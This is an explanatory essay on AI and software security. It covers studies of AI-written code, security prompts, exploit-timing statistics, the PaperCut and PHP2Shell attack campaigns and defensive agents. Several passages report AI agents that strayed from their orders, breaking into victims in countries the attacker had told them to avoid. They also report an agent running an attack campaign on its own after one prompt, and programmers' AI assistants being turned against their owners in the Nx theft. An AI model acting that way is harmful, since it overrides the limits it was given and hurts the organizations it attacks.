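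*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 functions written by people with AI versions of the same functions, so that both groups covered the same tasks. The AI versions had more security findings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java. In C, where programmers must manage memory by hand, the human versions had more high-severity findings. Most of the models in the study are now old. A small check of the newer Claude Opus 4.8 produced security findings on about a third of 600 tasks, but the researchers drew those tasks from a set they had selected for being troublesome.

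*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) attributes more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample to people, but this doesn't by itself show that people write less secure code than AI, because they may also have written more than 75% of the code. The paper also calls AI's net effect relatively positive. This is puzzling because its score subtracts the share of flaws AI fixed from the share it introduced, so a positive score means AI introduced a larger share than it fixed.

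In an older experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues, which Andročec (2026) cites in a study of security prompts, participants who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Those assistants were far weaker than today's, but false confidence may be just as common now that the applications look better. Overall, the evidence suggests that for ordinary web software, code from an agent working largely alone is somewhat less secure than human code. It doesn't support the claim that AI code is less secure everywhere.

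### Does asking for security help?

If a model leaves out protections because nobody requested them, the obvious remedy is to request them. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) had two coding agents each build 100 applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. Wu and colleagues repeated their test on four models with one extra sentence asking for secure code. *Broken by Default* (2026) tried general security instructions on five older models.

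| Study | Measure | Without the request | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andročec | Scanner findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks both working and secure | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| *Broken by Default* | Average rate of flawed code | 64.8% | 60.8% |

The age of the models probably explains some of the disagreement. *Broken by Default* tested models such as GPT-4o and found essentially no change in memory flaws, whereas three of Wu and colleagues' newer models reached about 50% on memory safety after the reminder. But the fourth, DeepSeek V4 Pro, improved by only about one point overall, and scores on information exposure stayed near the bottom for all four. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to existing projects, on which hints did little. Slides on SusVibes report that security rose by about three percentage points,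 while working code fell by up to seven.

Andročec's paragraph helped mainly with protections that a new application needs only once, such as safe cookie settings. But it also led the applications to use about twice as many outside packages, and the poisoned Nx package shows how much trust each one requires. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, while serious known flaws in their packages rose from 198 to 344. An earlier and much smaller experiment, *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026), had found that such a prompt removed every serious flaw from six applications, but the larger trial didn't reproduce that result.

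Some of the new packages were unnecessary. Among Node.js applications whose descriptions mentioned no users, 95% had login or session packages when the prompt included the security paragraph, compared with 45% otherwise. The agents had apparently read the requirements as a list of features to build. Twelve applications that met the requirements with simpler packages had no serious package flaws, while the 67 that used certain others averaged about five each. Twelve is a small sample, but the difference suggests that a prompt should name the packages as well as the protections.

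A more basic limitation of a good security prompt is that somebody must know what to put in it. A person who can ask for row-level security already has the knowledge that vibe coding was supposed to make unnecessary. Koul (2026) therefore argues in *The VibeSec Reckoning* for giving builders templates that are secure from the start, and Wiz wants AI tools to switch on Supabase's rules automatically. Lovable has already changed its model's standing instructions so that it treats secrets in browser code as a risk.

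Better models should also help, but the improvement so far has been modest. The highest security score on a leaderboard run by the security company Endor Labs was 17.3% in its *Agent Security League*. By April 2026 it was 24%, according to the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The best score for working code was about 85%. Platforms can make new applications private or refuse to publish a database without rules before that gap closes.

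The first version of an application also affects the security of code added later. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compared agents doing the same task in projects with secure and insecure existing code, and found that the new code could be drastically less secure when the existing code was insecure. An agent that adds a feature to a badly protected application may therefore copy the original mistake, even if it would have written safer code in a secure project.

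## How much time defenders have, and whether AI agents can help

Luttwak says the month defenders had to repair a critical flaw has shrunk to hours, because attackers now work out how to use a flaw so quickly. The month left time to test the repaired system, he told Globes. His claim concerns flaws that a software maker can fix but that thousands of customers must then patch on their own machines. No software maker will issue a patch for a missing database rule like Moltbook's, because only the site's owner can add it.

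How much time defenders have depends on when an attacker starts building an exploit, as well as how long it takes to build. If an attacker needs four hours but starts four days after the patch is released, defenders have more than four days.

### Time to exploit, time to patch and time to damage

Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. Time to patch is how long an organization takes to install the fix. If attackers break in before the fix is installed, the organization has only until they do damage to detect and remove them.

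Much of the best-known data comes from Mandiant, which investigates break-ins and, like Wiz, belongs to Google. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes Mandiant's findings from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds a figure from 2018 for comparison. In its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the security company Rapid7 reports how soon flaws are added to the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

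| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to exploit, counted from the patch | 63 days (2018) | −7 days | Help Net Security; Kutscher |
| Median time until a flaw joins the US list | 8.5 days | 5 days | Rapid7 |
| Mean time until a flaw joins the US list | 61 days | 28.5 days | Rapid7 |
| Median time from break-in to hand-off to a second criminal group | More than 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds | Kutscher |
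| Median time before anyone detects an intruder | 11 days | 14 days | Kutscher |

The 22-second figure covers criminals who break in and then pass their access to partners, such as ransomware gangs. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the partner's tools during the break-in, so the partner can start immediately. This closer coordination doesn't require AI. Meanwhile, intruders went unnoticed for longer than before, with a median of 122 days in espionage cases. Many spies want to stay hidden, so a defender who assumes that every attack will be over in minutes could miss them.

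Faster patching would also not prevent most break-ins. Exploits were the most common way in, but they accounted for only 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. Others began with a persuasive phone call or access left over from an earlier compromise.

### What an average of minus seven days means

The mean is negative because attackers exploited some flaws before the makers had released patches. A few very early attacks can pull a mean far down. If attackers exploit three flaws five days after the patch and a fourth 43 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, even though defenders had five days to deal with three of the four flaws. Attacks may well routinely come before the patch, as Kutscher concludes from the figure, but the mean can't establish this.

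Another widely repeated number is a median of ten hours between a flaw's disclosure and the first working exploit. Foxxe Labs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* credits this to M-Trends 2026, but Kutscher's summary of that report does not include it. Foxxe Labs also states that attackers exploit 28.3% of disclosed flaws within 24 hours, which is hard to reconcile with Rapid7's finding that attackers exploited only 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025. The 28.3% may originally have been a share of exploited flaws, not of all disclosed flaws. Neither number is a sound basis for a patching schedule.

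The 0.8% matters for Luttwak's advice because it shows that an organization needs to fix only a few flaws within hours, provided it can recognize which ones attackers will use. But Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

Rapid7's median of five days is good evidence that a month is too long, but it doesn't show that defenders have only hours. It measures attackers' speed imperfectly, because a flaw joins the US list only after someone has noticed an attack and officials have confirmed it. The first attack may have come much earlier, and the interval could shrink simply because officials work faster.

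None of these figures shows that AI caused the change. Spies using more zero-days would lower the average even if nobody used AI. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and blames most successful intrusions on human and systemic failures. That judgment predates the agent attacks of late 2026, so it doesn't refute what Luttwak said that June. But the statistics available to Luttwak then mostly covered a period when Google's own investigators thought AI played a minor role.

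### PaperCut: four days to patch

PaperCut makes software that organizations use to manage printing. On Thursday, August 27, 2026, it published an advisory about two flaws that together let an outsider run commands on a customer's print server. The following Monday, an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, set AI agents to work on the flaws. GreyNoise, a company that records attacks with a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute.

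The attacker downloaded PaperCut's advisory and the software from before and after the patch. The agents compared the two versions to see what the patch had changed, which pointed them to the flaw. This is an old technique, and it means every patch gives attackers a clue. About 70 minutes after starting, the agents were testing exploits. They also built a practice network with a vulnerable server and searched the internet for targets. They took control of a real server in Australia just under four hours after the start.

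The main campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of agents, running on a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex programming tool, broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. GreyNoise eventually identified 395 victim organizations in 48 countries.

An organization that patched within hours of the advisory, or over the weekend, would have escaped this campaign. One that took 30 days would have remained exposed until late September. The case therefore supports Luttwak's view that a month is too long and his claim about how quickly attackers can now build an exploit. The victims had four days mainly because the attacker didn't start sooner, and they can't count on that next time.

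According to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, other attackers were already using the flaws when PaperCut released its patch. PaperCut's time to exploit would therefore be negative in an average like Mandiant's, even though hundreds of organizations had four days to protect themselves.

After getting into the print server, the attacker gained full control of the wider network at only 12 organizations, taking between five and 144 minutes. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still works, but the attacker didn't follow up on every break-in, so some networks may have been lucky rather than well protected. One of the attacker's three routes to full control relied on flaws from 2021 that the victims had never patched. A new standard measured in hours would mean little to organizations that are years late in patching.

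### PHP2Shell: attacks before the patch

Faster patching could not have stopped the earliest attempt to exploit PHP2Shell, a set of PHP flaws that Wiz announced in October. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that Wiz and the security firm Calif found the flaws in August, with help from OpenAI. The PHP Foundation planned to release the patch on October 21. Amazon later discovered that somebody had tried an exploit on October 17 against one of its honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks. Nobody knows how that person learned of the flaws.

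On October 20, a user of the forum Hacker News leaked some details. The first request that looked like an exploit reached another set of decoys about 16 hours before the patch, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it.

Those numbers measure attempts, and Amazon couldn't tell whether the early ones would have worked on a real system. Red Code's *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (2026) reported the first confirmed success, again against a decoy, on October 26. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described a similar gap between attempts and damage. On October 28, Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reported that China-linked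 hackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and breach a network tied to the US government. An owner who patched within a day or two probably avoided most of the danger, even though the attempts had begun before the patch existed.

Until then, owners could shield their sites or switch them off. French public administrations and the University of Vienna took websites offline after the leak. A web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach a site, is a less drastic defense. Tzadik and colleagues thank Cloudflare, Amazon and others for preparing ready-made protections for customers who couldn't patch immediately. Such a firewall also blocked the PaperCut attacker at least once.

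This is slightly at odds with Luttwak's remark to Globes that a "static wall like a firewall" won't continue to work. He could fairly answer that a filter that gets new rules for each new flaw is hardly static. But defenders must know about a flaw to write a rule for it, as Wiz and its partners did here.

When only attackers know about a flaw, defenders have to look for signs of the attackers' activity. GreyNoise's *Threat Insights* describes eight surges of activity aimed at Cisco equipment before Cisco announced a critical zero-day, the earliest 39 days ahead. After a surge like this, owners could watch their devices more closely, but they wouldn't know which flaw to fix. Such patterns are also much easier to see once the attack is known.

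Some site owners will remain vulnerable because PHP's maintainers issue official patches only for version 8.2 and later. Anyone with an older version has to move to a newer one, which may mean rewriting parts of the site.

### What defensive agents can do

Luttwak wants defenders to use the newest models to find flaws before attackers do. Defensive agents, such as Wiz's Red, Blue and Green, can simulate attacks, investigate alarms and propose fixes.

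The evidence that AI agents can help defenders is strongest for finding flaws. The mistakes behind PHP2Shell had been in the code for decades, and turning them into an attack required a long chain of steps that differed with each target's memory. Tzadik and colleagues say that AI models let them build working exploits for several applications in hours. The security company Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in WordPress, the website software, according to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*. That flaw dated only from December 2025, and Searchlight Cyber published it in July 2026. But attackers then used it to plant hidden controls on servers whose owners hadn't patched them.

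Simulated attacks could help with the sorting problem in Rapid7's figures. If an agent can show which of a company's thousand known flaws would let somebody in, the company's staff can repair those first. A failed simulation is weaker evidence, because a better model may succeed next month. PHP2Shell, for example, looked too complicated to use until AI made the work practical.

The case that agents are faster than people is strongest for investigating alarms. *AI attackers strike in minutes, making safe patching critical* (Knight, 2026) reports an example from Tyler Lynch, a technology chief at IBM. A thief used a client's stolen password to get a key to paid AI services and put the key up for sale within four minutes. A buyer was using it a minute later. No human team would reliably catch that. But Lynch also recommends blocking AI services on accounts that don't need them, which would have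 prevented the theft without any agent.

UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) gives a similar example from the attacker's side. A recovered log shows an agent choosing targets and launching exploits after a single human prompt. The agent got stuck on one product because the installations it found lacked a convenient automatic login, so it looked for easier victims. Ordinary good configuration stopped the campaign, which shows that defenders don't always need AI to stop an AI-driven attack.

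There is much less independent evidence on agents that investigate and repair than on agents that find flaws, because most published claims about the former come from companies that sell them. A convincing test would compare teams with and without agents, and count the time saved, the real attacks the agents dismissed and the systems their fixes broke. The closest independent measurement is the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, in which even the best model usually failed to write code that was both working and secure. Repair agents may do considerably better, because fixing a flaw already pointed out should be easier than avoiding one nobody has mentioned. The benchmark result is still a reason to check their patches before installing them.

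### Fixing is slower than finding

The time that checking takes is the main practical objection to Luttwak's remedy. Lynch argues that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck, and cites 2,000 vulnerabilities logged in September 2026 in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. He says that for banks, hospitals and governments, a fast fix that breaks a working system is itself an incident. The month that Luttwak says defenders used to have was partly for testing, so a company that cuts it to hours must test much faster or test less.

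PHP2Shell supports Lynch's argument. AI helped researchers find the flaws in August, but the patch came out at least seven weeks later, after the teams had searched for variants, prepared protections and verified the repair. This was careful work on software that runs most of the web, and rushing it might have been worse, but the delay also gave someone time to learn about the flaws.

Daniel Shechter, who runs the security company Miggo, proposes shielding a flaw immediately and patching it later. "If you cannot patch in under one hour, maybe you should do something else," he says in *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later* (Stevens, 2026). Shechter sells shielding and Lynch's employer sells patching software, so each has a commercial interest in the bottleneck he identifies. Even so, shielding first and patching later suits both of the autumn's big cases. A blocking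 rule is also usually easier to undo than a patch, so it is safer to let a machine apply one without human approval.

An agent that can repair a company's systems can also damage them. The Nx thief used programmers' own AI assistants against them, and Kutscher describes malware called QUIETVAULT that does the same to search for configuration files. A defensive agent with permission to change live systems would be a far more valuable target than a programmer's assistant.

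A defender's agent could also do harm with no attacker involved. The PaperCut attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, yet GreyNoise found victims in several of them, including Kazakhstan. Unwanted break-ins matter little to an attacker, but a hospital could be badly disrupted if its agent disconnected the wrong machine. Requiring a person to approve each change reduces that risk but brings back the delay the agent was supposed to remove. A sensible compromise is to let agents take narrow, reversible measures on their own, such as suspending a stolen key, and to require human approval for changes that are hard to reverse.

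### Who gains from the arms race

Luttwak expects the arms race to eventually make systems more secure, at least for those who respond quickly. The security technologist Bruce Schneier has similarly argued that AI favors attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. There is good reason to expect this, because software makers can use AI to permanently remove flaws before releasing a product. Meanwhile, attackers can search for flaws in all the software already installed.

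How long the short term lasts depends on how quickly organizations replace old software, and they do it slowly. Some websites still run versions of PHP that will never receive another official fix, and some victims of attacks on PaperCut software had ignored patches for five years. Better models will make these systems easier to attack but won't make their owners replace them any sooner.

AI doesn't help all attackers equally either. Cisco Talos reports that it greatly strengthens skilled attackers, while others get weak tools they can't improve. Talos advises defenders to adopt AI too, and expects agents to take on more of the work as flaws and alarms multiply. Defenders probably differ in skill too. A large company with a security team can test an agent's advice and notice when it is wrong.

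Nearly half of the compromised PaperCut systems belonged to schools and other educational organizations, probably because so many of them use the product. Few schools have anyone who could run the newest AI model against their own network every week. They would gain more from automatic updates, or from paying a provider to host and patch the software. PaperCut already sells a hosted version, and the two flaws were in the editions that customers run themselves.
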